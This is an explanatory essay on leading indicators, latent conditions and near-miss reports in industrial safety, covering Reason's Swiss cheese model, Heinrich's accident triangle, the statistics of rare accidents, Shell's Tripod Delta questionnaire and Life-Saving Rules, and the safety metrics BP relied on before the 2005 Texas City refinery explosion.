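# Leading indicators and near-miss reports as measures of latent conditions before accidents

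## Latent conditions, near misses and what counts as predicting an accident

In industrial safety, a leading indicator is a measure of safety equipment or working conditions that an organisation uses to foresee harm. A lagging indicator, such as an injury rate, measures harm that has already happened. Interest in leading indicators comes from the observation that many large accidents grow out of faults that existed in an organisation for months or years before anyone was harmed. Since the 1970s, oil and chemical companies, airlines and nuclear regulators have tried to find such faults early by scoring working conditions, checking safety equipment and collecting reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Researchers have recently proposed similar measures for AI companies.

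Much of the theory dates from the 1980s, when a pesticide plant at Bhopal leaked poison gas, the space shuttle Challenger broke up, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded and a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues (2017) reviewed the safety research of those years in *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha*. They concluded that by the end of the decade researchers could use their theories to explain disasters, but not to predict how likely the next one was or what form it would take.

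### Active failures and latent conditions

Most of the field still uses the vocabulary of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, divided the human contribution to disasters into active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by people at the point of operation (pilots, train drivers, control-room staff) that takes effect almost at once. A latent condition is a weakness that comes from design, management or maintenance and lies dormant until other events combine with it.

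In a hypothetical house fire, the battery in the kitchen smoke alarm had gone flat in March without anyone noticing, and the back door key had been kept upstairs since a burglary down the street. One evening in October, somebody left a pan of oil on the hob to answer the phone, and the oil caught fire. Leaving the pan was the active failure. The flat battery and the missing key were latent conditions, which had done no harm before the fire. The alarm and the door are both barriers, which are equipment, procedures or checks meant to stop a hazard from causing harm.

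Moving the key was sensible, and decisions like it are why Reason changed his term from "latent failure" to "latent condition". Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) report in *Good and bad reasons* that he did so on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can create a weakness in a system without being a mistake. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) writes that such weaknesses do damage in two ways. They make errors more likely (through understaffing, fatigue or time pressure), and they leave long-lasting gaps in the barriers, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

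Reason's early numbers came from American nuclear plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had sorted the 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. By Reason's count, operators started only about 8 percent of those causes, and most came from maintenance or from decisions higher up. This is decent evidence about where investigators find causes after something goes wrong. But it doesn't show how many plants had equally deficient procedures in 1983 and ran without incident, and that comparison is necessary for using deficient procedures as a warning sign.

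The famous picture of the theory began on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, when Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added holes. The planes later became slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, and each hole is a weakness in it, either an active failure or a latent condition. The holes open, close and move, and harm occurs only when holes in all the slices line up.

Some critics have read this as a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers that no failure in the picture causes the next one, and that each is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient. Dormant holes matter because they can make an accident far more likely. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million, so major accidents at well-defended sites should be very rare. Hopkins argues that they still happen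 because barriers that people believed were in place were not. If months of bad maintenance have disabled two of the three, the chance rises to one in a hundred, and quite possibly nobody on the site knows it.

However, people who use the Swiss cheese model interpret it differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who said they knew the model well. Only 26 of them identified an active error as one of the holes, and only 28 thought that a hole could be a latent error. The respondents were volunteers and probably more interested in the subject than most, so the wider profession may well do worse. Anyone who proposes to count holes therefore needs to define them first.

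### Whether anyone can see them beforehand

Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", germs that a person can carry without falling ill until stress or some other trigger occurs. He assumed that accidents become more likely as a system holds more pathogens, and that someone with enough access and knowledge can assess the pathogens, even though nobody can foresee all the local triggers. These assumptions led to the hope of finding a general sign of an organisation's condition that a specialist could measure before an accident, as a doctor measures blood pressure in a patient who feels well.

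In 1990 Reason wrote that his comparison of latent failures to pathogens was "far from being a workable theory". He thought it looked uncomfortably like accident proneness, the discredited idea that certain people are constitutionally liable to accidents. That idea failed when researchers found that the group of people with the most accidents kept changing. The pathogen idea would fail too, he thought, if investigators could recognise latent failures only after the event. It needed a general set of indicators with clearly demonstrated connections to accident liability across many kinds of system. Tripod Delta, an oil-industry questionnaire that scores eleven classes of organisational weakness, was an early attempt at such a set. Ten years later Reason stated flatly, without giving a reference, that managers can identify and remedy latent conditions before an adverse event.

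Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, argue that investigators find latent conditions largely because they look for them. Their main case is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in 1999. The official report listed deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. But the captain had ordered the first officer to abandon the landing and then, about four seconds later, pulled back the thrust levers without saying anything. An inspection of any organisation would find defects, and most of the time they have no consequences.

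They also report a concession by Reason himself, which seems to me the more damaging point.

At two aviation conferences in 2003, he conceded that remote, upstream factors have little causal specificity, that many systems share them, and that only factors closer to the event distinguish accidents from normal states. A measure that has the same value at sites with and without accidents cannot warn anybody. His remarks are reported second-hand and cover only remote factors, so measures nearer the hazard may still help predict accidents. For a house fire, such a measure would be whether the smoke alarm works rather than whether the household is well run.

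A weakness can go unnoticed even when it is close to the hazard. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter on incident reporting, describes a fire on the research ship Aurora Australis, where diesel from a split fuel line reached hot turbochargers. According to the official findings it quotes, engineers had fitted flexible hoses under the floor plates without approval, and knowledge of them was lost as the engineers moved on. Other flexible hoses on the engines were in plain view, but the surveyors still did not realise that nobody had approved the modifications.

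### Near misses and the accident triangle

Suppose a neighbour smells the smoking oil and turns off the hob. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a barrier worked or, as here, because of luck. Reason argues that without detailed analysis of near misses, an organisation cannot know where the limit of safe operation is until it has an accident.

A count of near misses is hard to interpret, though, because somebody has to judge whether each event could have turned out worse. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes a confidential reporting system in which British railway staff rated the potential consequences of the events they had seen. They rated a third of the events as potentially fatal. The count also depends on the reporting rate, the share of events that somebody reports, which can double while the number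 of events stays the same.

The case for collecting near-miss reports goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance. In 1931 he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, one disables somebody, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury. Frank Bird later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found that for each serious injury there were 10 minor ones, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Bird thought it foolish to direct all effort at the few serious injuries.

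This triangle combines two ideas. The first is that the ratio is stable, so reducing small events reduces large ones in proportion. Wright points out that studies give incompatible ratios (a West German set has 70,000 near accidents for each death) and that none of them establishes stability over time. The second is the shared-cause assumption, that small and large events have the same causes. A ratio is not evidence for this, since a town might have one murder for every few thousand parking fines, year after year, even though the two have different causes and preventing illegal parking would not prevent murders.

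Heinrich did have separate evidence on causes. He assigned a single cause to each of 50,000 accidents, apparently by himself, and the mix of causes was similar at every level of severity. The 1980 edition of his book, with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, withdrew the claim. Handling materials accounted for 25 percent of temporary total disabilities but only 6 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities, while electricity accounted for almost no temporary total disabilities but 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Wright objects that relying on such figures confuses the frequency and severity of injuries with the causes of accidents.

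The safety researcher Andrew Hale proposes a narrower version of the common cause hypothesis that looks more defensible. He gives each type of event its own triangle and argues that only near misses that could have become serious are likely to share causes with serious accidents. In a kitchen, smoking pans would then provide a good deal of information about fires, while cut fingers would provide none. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, define the assumption more loosely, as the idea that similar networks of influencing factors lie behind both near misses and bad outcomes. Tests have had mixed results. Wright's comparison of 240 railway incidents gave the assumption qualified support, but *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, a study of 99 serious accidents, found evidence against it.

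### Four different claims

Suppose a chemical company tracks the share of its pressure-relief valves that are overdue for inspection and calls this a leading indicator. It could mean any of four things:

1. The indicator measures a real weakness. Overdue valves are in fact likelier to stick.
2. Bad readings go with past accidents. Sites with many overdue valves have had more explosions.
3. Bad readings foretell later accidents. Sites with many overdue valves this year will have more explosions in the years to come.
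4. Acting on the indicator prevents accidents. A site that clears its backlog has fewer explosions than it would otherwise have had.

People often confuse the different claims made about leading indicators and near-miss reports. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure taken now is associated with later accidents, and it concerns only the claim about those accidents.

Bench tests can show that overdue valves stick, but a company's explosions may still come from corroded pipes. An indicator may also be associated with past accidents because the accidents affected the measurement. After an explosion, inspectors count more carefully and find more overdue valves, and workers who have lived through a fire rate their managers worse on questionnaires. Measuring before any accident happens removes that problem, but a backlog may still be merely typical of old, underfunded plants. In that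 case, a manager could clear it by closing work orders on paper without making the plant safer.

Hopkins argues that preventing accidents doesn't require predicting the future, only learning how a past accident might have been prevented and making those changes. He is right about repairs. If every site has the same badly designed valve, replacing it will save lives, even though a count of bad valves can't show which site will explode because it is the same everywhere. But a company that uses a score to choose which site to inspect, or to reassure its board, needs sites with worse scores to have more accidents later, and Hopkins's argument doesn't show that they do.

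Reason wrote in 1990 that feedback improves safety only if senior managers act on it in time, and that some of them punish the person who reports a problem or fix only the one item in the complaint. When managers do act well, researchers have more trouble judging whether an indicator predicts accidents. If every site with a bad reading is properly repaired, bad readings stop preceding accidents, and a useful indicator looks worthless.

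### The arithmetic of rare events

Even when an indicator does predict accidents, the accident record will rarely show it. For example, a hundred sites that average one major accident per 200 site-years would be expected to have five in ten years. If an indicator flags half of the sites, and the risk at those fifty is double the risk at the rest, the overall average of 1 in 200 means that a flagged site has a 1 in 150 chance of an accident in a given year and an unflagged site 1 in 300.

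Suppose five accidents happen. If the indicator were worthless, each would have a 1/2 chance of falling in the flagged half. The chance of all five falling there would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, about 3 percent, and the chance of at least four would be 6/32, about 19 percent. A one-sided test at the conventional 5 percent level therefore succeeds only if all five accidents fall in the flagged half. Because that half actually has twice the risk of the other, each accident has a 2/3 chance of falling there, and the chance for all five is (2/3)⁵ = 32/243, about 13 percent. The test would fail to confirm a good indicator about 87 times in 100.

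That assumes the decade has five accidents. If accidents happen independently, about 44 percent of decades will have four or fewer, and then no result can pass the test, because even four out of four has a 1 in 16 probability by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubled risk, the researcher would need close to 60 accidents, which would take these hundred sites about 120 years.

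A single site's record is no more informative. A manager who ignores the flag will see an accident on average once in 150 years, and only about one flagged site in fifteen will have one in a decade. Showing that repairs work is even harder. If all fifty flagged sites reduced their risk to the level of the others, the expected number of accidents per decade would fall from 5 to about 3.3, but even without repairs, roughly one decade in four would have three or fewer.

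So most studies count something more common, usually injuries or small releases of gas and liquid, as a stand-in for major accidents. Swuste and colleagues describe evaluations from the 1980s that used sick leave after accidents. This measure is distorted by recording biases and by regression to the mean, because a company that starts a safety programme after a terrible year would probably have had a better next year anyway. The larger problem is that small events can stand in for large ones only if they share causes, so the evidence for leading indicators also depends on the assumption behind near-miss reporting.

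It seems doubtful that injury rates indicate how well a plant manages process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases). Wright cites a 1993 analysis of chemical plants by Tinline and a colleague, who found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and losses of containment, either within companies or between them. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that nearly all the lost-time injuries happened away from the chemical process, to people walking around the site or using the stairs.

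## Tripod Delta and the scoring of general failure types

In the late 1980s Shell paid psychologists at two universities, including Reason, to find a way to measure latent conditions before they contributed to an accident. They developed the Tripod Delta questionnaire, which asks workers about small, recent difficulties in their jobs.

### How Shell came to commission it

In 1807 a ship loaded with gunpowder exploded in Leiden and destroyed much of the city. The captain had lit a cooking fire on board. In 1982 the psychologist Willem Wagenaar gave his inaugural lecture as a professor at Leiden about the disaster. He argued that blaming only the captain was probably wrong, because many other people had made decisions that led to the explosion.

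According to Swuste and colleagues, Wagenaar and his Leiden colleague Jop Groeneweg later re-analysed 100 shipping accidents. Human error was the main contributing factor in 28 percent of them, but people had also played some part in the technical failures. Most of the accidents were so complicated that the crew could hardly have foreseen the results of their actions, and Wagenaar called them "impossible accidents". He thought the causes of human error were far less varied than the accidents that follow, so removing one cause might prevent a whole class of accidents.

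A senior manager in Shell's exploration and production division decided that too many people were dying in its operations. He asked a local manager, Koos Visser, to act, and Visser funded research by Wagenaar in Leiden and Reason in Manchester. They named the project Tripod after a three-legged dog in Gabon that was put down because someone wrongly thought it had rabies. *Towards a new tool for measuring Safety Management Systems performance* (Cambon, Guarnieri and Groeneweg, 2006) gives 1986 as the starting date, whereas according to *Accident Investigation Using the Tripod Method* (1994) Shell commissioned the research in 1988.

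The questionnaire came first. Tripod Beta, a method for tracing an accident back to latent conditions after it has happened, came later.

### Why the researchers measured conditions

A company that wants fewer accidents could simply count unsafe acts, such as driving without a seat belt, and try to stop them. Groeneweg explains why the Tripod researchers did something else in his part of a chapter by Van de Kerckhove, Groeneweg and colleagues (2011), *Audits, Inspections and Investigations*, from an encyclopaedia of the International Labour Office. He compares six ways of controlling human error:

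- Foolproof equipment adds little to safety in places that are already well designed, partly because workers treat it as a challenge.
- Instructions are cheap, but he rates their effect as low. Most people know perfectly well that a thing is dangerous and do it anyway, to save time or make the job easier.
- Reward and punishment get a medium rating. The effect is usually short-lived, and punishing somebody for a slip that they could not control achieves nothing.
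- Motivation campaigns help only in combination with other methods.
- Choosing better-trained people is expensive and has a medium effect at most.
- A change to the working environment can have a large effect, although it may cost a lot.

These ratings draw on Wagenaar's work, but they are judgements, and Groeneweg gives no accident rates for any of the six. He had a low opinion of instructions and punishment, but later reported good results from a programme that relied on both.

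In his model of an accident, managers' decisions shape working conditions. These put people in a state of mind, such as haste, in which they are more likely to do something wrong. The wrong act leads to an operational disturbance, which becomes an accident if the defences fail. In his example, a car sliding off the road is the disturbance, and the accident is the death of a driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt. Managers can't control how hurried the driver feels, but they can change a delivery schedule that is too tight. *TRIPOD DELTA* (1998), a paper for petroleum engineers, likewise describes the aim as controlling the business process, with less attention to individual workers or accidents.

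Cambon and colleagues picture the organisation as a marble on a rough plateau. Disturbances set the marble moving, barriers stand in its way, and an accident or a lesser incident occurs if it rolls off the edge. Nobody can predict which way the marble will roll, but managers can shape the plateau so that it tends to return to the middle. The developers therefore claimed that sites with worse conditions are more likely to have an accident, but never that they could foresee a particular one. Accident records could in principle confirm or refute the first claim.

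### The eleven types

Groeneweg is a co-author of two different accounts of where the list of types came from. One says that the researchers extracted it from the literature, and the other mentions brainstorming, audit reports and studies of accident scenarios. Here are the eleven general failure types, each with an example from an imaginary gas plant:

1. Design: a fitter can reach a valve only by standing on a pipe.
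2. Hardware: the site has one portable gas detector, and it is broken.
3. Procedures: the start-up instructions describe a pump that the company replaced last year.
4. Error-enforcing conditions: the night shift has to read small gauges in bad light.
5. Housekeeping: hoses and scrap metal lie across a walkway.
6. Training: a new operator has never practised an emergency shutdown.
7. Incompatible goals: a supervisor who stops production to fix a leak loses a bonus.
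8. Communication: the day shift removes a safety valve for repair and doesn't tell the night shift.
9. Organisation: two departments each think that the other looks after the fire pumps.
10. Maintenance management: nobody orders spare parts until a machine breaks down.
11. Defences: the sprinklers don't reach the newest storage tank.

Later texts say "basic risk factor", because the initials GFT already had a meaning in Dutch, to do with waste disposal.

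Groeneweg concedes that two of the types don't fit the definition. Maintenance management is a mixture of the others, but he lists it separately because maintenance matters in so many accidents and most companies have a department for it. Defences only limit the harm once a disturbance has begun, and don't provoke errors. The remaining types describe the ordinary running of a business. According to Swuste and colleagues, the developers thought that bad design gets people into trouble both on an oil rig and in a lemonade factory.

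### From questions to a profile

The first step is to turn each failure type into yes-or-no questions that workers can answer from recent experience. For communication, Van de Kerckhove and colleagues print a sample list, which includes whether the worker has turned up in the past four weeks for a meeting that didn't take place. A cancelled meeting is a sign that messages don't reach people, though it isn't dangerous itself. Enough such signs suggest that management has lost control of communication. Most questions have a time limit, so that workers report particular events rather than a general impression. The developers would normally adapt the questions to each industry, since a drilling crew has different daily troubles from a construction firm.

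A checklist contains 20 questions for each type, 220 in all. Software or a researcher draws them more or less at random from a central database, which held a few hundred questions when Groeneweg wrote his article and about 1,500 by 2006. Successive checklists cannot share questions, every checklist must have the same overall difficulty, and the questions must cover every aspect of a type. The hardware questions, for example, must cover missing as well as broken equipment.

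Workers then fill in the checklist anonymously and have to explain their answers. Someone who reports using an outdated procedure, for example, has to name it and describe the circumstances, which makes careless answers less likely and helps managers see what to repair.

A worker's percentage for a failure type is the number of desired answers divided by the number of questions the worker answered with yes or no, so "not applicable" and "don't know" don't count. The developers average these percentages over the workers and compare the result with other organisations in the same industry and region. The final score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score is better. A score of 70 puts the organisation among the best 30 percent of its peers. A score of 100 means only that it is the best of them, so it may still perform badly if the whole industry does.

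Together, the eleven scores form the failure state profile, which Groeneweg calls a system safety profile. Managers give spending priority to the types that score below the industry average. Groeneweg warns against taking resources away from the types with high scores, since those resources probably keep the scores high. After the repairs, workers answer a new checklist and the managers compare the two profiles.

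An invented example shows how the numbers behave. A chemical plant has 40 workers. One of them answers the 20 questions on communication. Three don't apply to her and she doesn't know the answer to another, which leaves 16. Ten of her answers are the desired ones, so her percentage is 10/16, or 62.5. Suppose that the average over all 40 workers is also 62.5, and that comparable plants have an average of 68 with a standard deviation of 8. The plant is about 0.7 standard deviations below the average. If the percentages follow a normal curve, about a quarter of plants do worse, and the score is 25. The full profile, and a second one from a year later, might look like this:

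| General failure type | First survey (invented) | One year later (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 48 | 50 |
| Hardware | 81 | 74 |
| Procedures | 22 | 41 |
| Error-enforcing conditions | 35 | 38 |
| Housekeeping | 88 | 85 |
| Training | 55 | 57 |
| Incompatible goals | 18 | 20 |
| Communication | 25 | 52 |
| Organisation | 46 | 44 |
| Maintenance management | 52 | 49 |
| Defences | 79 | 80 |

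The first column averages 50, so a single overall grade would have made this plant look ordinary. The managers choose the three lowest-scoring types. They end the supervisors' output bonus, rewrite the start-up instructions and introduce a written handover between shifts.

A year later, the score for communication has risen from 25 to 52. This corresponds to an increase in the workers' average from 62.5 to about 68.4 percent, or little more than one extra desired answer per 20 questions. Most plants are close to the industry average, so a small change moves a plant past many others. With 40 workers and a fresh set of questions, chance could shift a score by ten points, so the fall in hardware from 81 to 74 probably means nothing. The managers also picked the three lowest scores, some of which were low partly by bad luck and would have risen anyway. Because the scale is relative, a plant that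 improved as fast as its competitors would see no change in its score.

### What the developers have tested

The published evidence for Tripod Delta mostly concerns the claim that it measures real weaknesses, and not any link between its scores and accidents.

Groeneweg writes that extensive tests have ensured that every question in the database is valid and indicates the general failure type it belongs to. Employees of more than 250 organisations in Western Europe, including chemical companies, refineries and construction firms, answered the sample questions on communication, and his distribution of scores dates from May 1995. That is a respectable sample for working out a normal score, but he reports no accident figures for those organisations.

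The sample list also raises doubt about how the developers chose the desirable answers. A worker earns a point for saying that extreme noise makes it hard for people to understand each other in parts of the workplace. A worker loses a point for saying that the organisation has a suggestion box, and another for saying that office managers stayed at least four hours on their last site visit. The suggestion box may be scored this way because a company where people talk to their managers might not need one. The scoring of the noise question looks like a misprint. Groeneweg doesn't explain any of these scores, and without an explanation or an accident record, readers can't tell a surprising discovery from a mistake.

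He goes on to compare two organisations. The first has excellent scores for housekeeping, hardware and defences but is below average on procedures, incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions. The second is exactly average on everything. A visitor would prefer the first, but Groeneweg concludes that the second is safer "according to the accident causation model". He derives this conclusion from the theory that the questionnaire is based on, so the comparison does not test the theory. A test would require following a few dozen such pairs for some years and counting the injuries.

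Cambon and colleagues wanted to use Tripod Delta to test whether a company's safety management system affects daily work or exists only on paper. They judged it the most suitable of 21 methods that deal with organisational factors, with validation as one of their criteria. They then linked about 900 of its questions to 14 safety management processes, such as training and emergency preparedness, and began a trial at one French plant. They hadn't yet combined the results when they wrote the paper, and the profile they print is for an imaginary company.

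They state that extensive field studies have shown the eleven factors to be valid for all industrial applications. They cite the 2002 edition of Groeneweg's book, *Controlling the Controllable*, for this, but report no sites, accident counts or size of association from it. Groeneweg is also one of the paper's three authors, so the trial can't serve as outside confirmation of the statement, though it may still be true. They didn't compare the scores with accidents before or after the survey.

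Related work gives some reason for caution about claiming that Tripod Delta is valid in all industries. Sicco van As, at the University of Groningen, studied a scale of his own rather than Tripod. He built it to measure how accident-prone organisations are, mostly in the chemical industry. Different checks of its validity gave different results. Van As concluded that the scale had only limited validity, that it seemed acceptable for comparisons within the chemical industry, and that each industry probably needed its own version of the accident part.

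No independent team appears to have published a prospective test of Tripod Delta, in which researchers score a set of sites and then track whether those with bad profiles have more accidents. This is rather surprising, because injuries are much more common than explosions. If the 250 organisations in Groeneweg's sample had only two lost-time injuries each per year, a single year would have produced 500 injuries to compare with the scores. That should be enough to detect a doubling of risk, even after adjusting for the size and type of site. Such a study would be useful, though it would provide little evidence about rare disasters. By 1991, researchers had made this comparison for a rival audit, the International Safety Rating System, but according to Swuste and colleagues they never found a clear relationship.

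This may be partly because interest moved to accident investigation. The Tripod Foundation's *What is Tripod?* still advertises the model as a way to find the causes of accidents before they happen. But the foundation publishes its official method, and accredits training courses and practitioners, for Tripod Beta, which starts from an accident.

### Objections to the method

The questionnaire depends on what workers know and are willing to say. Its developers assumed that some people on a site already know its weaknesses, which is surely right for clumsy procedures or missing tools but much less plausible for hidden faults. A crew like the one on the Aurora Australis can't report unapproved fuel hoses that it doesn't know about. The questionnaire might still have picked up general disorder in the ship's records of modifications, which its developers would say is its purpose.

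To encourage honesty, workers answer anonymously and report particular events that others could check. These precautions are sensible, but they conflict, because on a site with 40 people a detailed account of which procedure was out of date, and on which job, may well identify the person who wrote it. Managers who earn a bonus for a good profile would also have a reason to let staff know before the survey which answers they want. Drawing new questions every time prevents staff from memorizing the answers that score well, but they could still guess them, since most people could tell that answering "yes" to a question about unreadable procedures would hurt the score.

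Another objection is that the categories can fit any accident after the event. The definition of the organisation type covers failures due to the way in which the company "is operated", and it's hard to think of an accident at work that it would exclude. Groeneweg's answer is that investigators should combine about ten similar accidents before drawing expensive conclusions. In one of his examples, housekeeping looked like a major problem in a single accident but turned out to be minor across four. He also cites evidence that investigators can classify causes very reliably, but two people can agree perfectly that a cause belongs under "organisation" without showing that it made the accident more likely.

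The objection is stronger against Tripod Beta than against Tripod Delta. A Tripod Beta investigator has plenty of freedom in fitting a past accident to eleven broad failure types, whereas a Tripod Delta survey gives each type a definite score before any accident. If anyone compared these scores with later accidents, for instance by checking whether a site's worst-scoring types were also the most common types in its accidents, there would be a real chance of a mismatch.

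### Reason's pendulum and the Life-Saving Rules

In his 1997 book, Reason himself wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" in attempts to find errors distant in time and place from the accident. Groeneweg and van Dijk's 2011 paper *Is de slingerbeweging te ver doorgeslagen?* ("Has the pendulum swung too far?") attributes to the same book the more specific argument that the number of latent failures investigators find depends on their resources and not on how sick the system is. Reason made a similar concession in 2003.

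This is a serious problem for a questionnaire that scores latent conditions. One possible defence is that every site has some bad procedures, and Tripod Delta measures how a site compares with others. Such a comparison can distinguish between sites that share a weakness, just as doctors find cholesterol levels informative even though nearly everyone has some cholesterol in their blood. But doctors know this because they measured cholesterol in thousands of people and then recorded who had heart attacks.

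Groeneweg and van Dijk (the latter worked at Shell) accept much of the criticism. They add that a forgotten step may have no organisational cause, that hindsight exaggerates the link between an old decision and an accident, and that some investigators have merely moved the blame from workers to managers. They still think organisational repairs give the most lasting results. Their main practical complaint is that these repairs take years, which is too long for a company whose employees are dying.

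Shell therefore looked for the behaviour that had removed the last barrier between the victim and death. Researchers went through more than 300 fatal accidents from 1995 to 2006 that investigators had already analysed with Tripod Beta. They listed the fifteen most common kinds of behaviour and turned the list into twelve Life-Saving Rules. Workers must, for example, wear a seat belt, test for gas when required, and never walk under a suspended load. Shell briefed almost 500,000 employees and contractors in about three months, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2009. Breaking one could lead to anything from a verbal warning to dismissal.

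Accidents at Shell killed an average of 31 people a year from 2004 to 2008, and 16 a year in 2009 and 2010. At the earlier rate, about 62 people would have died in those two years, but about 32 did. Chance would hardly ever produce a drop that large if each death were a separate event, but one crash or fire can kill several people, which makes chance harder to rule out.

It's harder to say how much of the fall was due to the rules. The rules weren't in force for the first six months of the period, there was no comparison group, and Shell had started the programme because its leaders were worried about the number of deaths, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Less serious injuries also became rarer. Groeneweg and van Dijk count this as a side benefit, but it could equally mean that Shell was getting safer for other reasons. They call the result encouraging and say it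 is too early to judge the long-term effect.

Even so, the evidence for the rules is better than anything published for Tripod Delta, because it includes counts of deaths before and after. It also fits poorly with Groeneweg's earlier ranking, since the programme told people what to do and punished them if they didn't, approaches he had rated as low and medium. He and van Dijk acknowledge that the success goes against the usual theories.

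Their account still gives the organisation a role. Most of the violations behind those 300 deaths were not selfish. Workers broke rules because the situation pushed them to or because they thought it would help the company, and the second pattern was even clearer among managers. In Tripod's terms, this is a failure of incompatible goals. Groeneweg and van Dijk also believe that such rules can succeed only in a company with an advanced safety culture, where people accept that they must do a job safely or not at all, whatever the cost. If so, a measure of organisational conditions might help to predict where the rules will work, which is a more modest aim than predicting accidents.

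Shell also began to count violations of each rule, which is an indicator much closer to the hazard than a cancelled meeting. From July 2009 to December 2010, speeding or using a phone while driving accounted for 29 percent of recorded violations, and failing to test for gas for 0.7 percent. These shares can't show which rule people break most often, because an unfastened seat belt is easy to see, while a skipped gas test leaves no sign unless gas is present. Groeneweg and van Dijk also point out that the rules are mainly about personal safety and can't prevent somebody from designing a process plant badly.

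## The Texas City explosion and the process-safety indicators that followed

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, even though the company had previously had few personal injuries. The accident is the main reason oil and chemical companies now keep separate statistics for process safety. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

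### How the tower overflowed

After a month of maintenance, workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower that separated light from heavy petroleum liquids. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, although the start-up instructions required them to send some to storage. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and it showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. A separate alarm that should have sounded when the liquid reached 7.9 feet did not go off.

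The liquid eventually overflowed from the top of the tower into a pipe that ran 148 feet down the outside to three relief valves. Its weight raised the pressure there from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and the valves opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum from the 1950s with a stack open to the air, and the liquid shot out of the stack. It evaporated into a cloud that an idling diesel pickup probably ignited. All 15 of the dead were contractors working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

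People knew about most of the latent conditions at Texas City, unlike the unapproved hoses on the Aurora Australis. Managers had heard before the start-up that the level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. In 2002, BP engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, but the company chose a cheaper option.

There had also been near misses. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and in nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. A computer stored these readings, but nobody reviewed them. The stack had released flammable material eight times before. Staff recorded five of these as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

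Most start-ups had high levels, from which the company could have learned that the gauge was useless during start-ups, a problem it could repair without forecasting an accident. A high level could not have identified this start-up as the one to stop, because high levels were common and no earlier start-up had ended in disaster.

### What BP was measuring

BP relied mainly on injury rates to measure safety. The usual American rate is the number of recordable injuries for every 100 full-time workers in a year. BP's rate counted a death the same as an injury. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the chief executive of BP's refining business that their rate was the "best ever". Three workers died at the site that year. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance might also be the best ever.

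A BP vice-president told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because personal injury rates had improved. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. After the explosion, it found 301 serious wilful violations at the refinery and fined BP $21 million.

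BP also had counts of how often oil, gas or other material escaped from equipment at Texas City. These rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up on the CSB's recommendation to examine its American refineries, under former secretary of state James Baker. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, but the refinery conceded in its 2005 business plan that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

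The refinery aimed to complete 90 percent of its process-safety actions, such as repairs that an audit had called for, on time. The share it completed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety blamed the 2003 decision to remove this figure from the bonus formula. That is plausible, but the 95 percent may also have been overstated, since bonuses had depended on it.

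In 2003 BP's safety staff told a committee of the board that they would track two process-safety measures, releases and overdue inspections. Their next annual report to the committee had no figures for either. At Texas City, releases rose by 52 percent from 2002 to 2004, while overdue inspections fell from 2,105 to 1,788. The inspection figures are incomplete, so the fall may not be real, but a board that saw only overdue inspections, the leading indicator, would have been reassured.

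In late 2004 a consulting firm, Telos, surveyed 1,080 refinery employees and interviewed 112. It reported in January 2005 that fear of a catastrophe was exceptionally high at the refinery, and that workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts. The business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, contained a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

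That forecast didn't require any special insight, because 23 workers had died at the site in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had been separate events, the average rate would give a 54 percent chance of at least one death in twelve months and 68 percent in eighteen. Some of them happened together, so the true chances were lower. Any work-related death, even from a fall off a ladder, would have fulfilled the forecast. A safety manager's February email about being on the verge of "something bigger" is more impressive.

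The warnings were also chosen after the event. The CSB reviewed more than 30,000 documents knowing what had happened, and the Baker panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, four of which did not have such a disaster. Texas City reported far more releases than the others, none of which had many more than 100 in any year. But it was also the largest and most complex, so any measure that grows with size would have picked it out, even one with no value as a warning.

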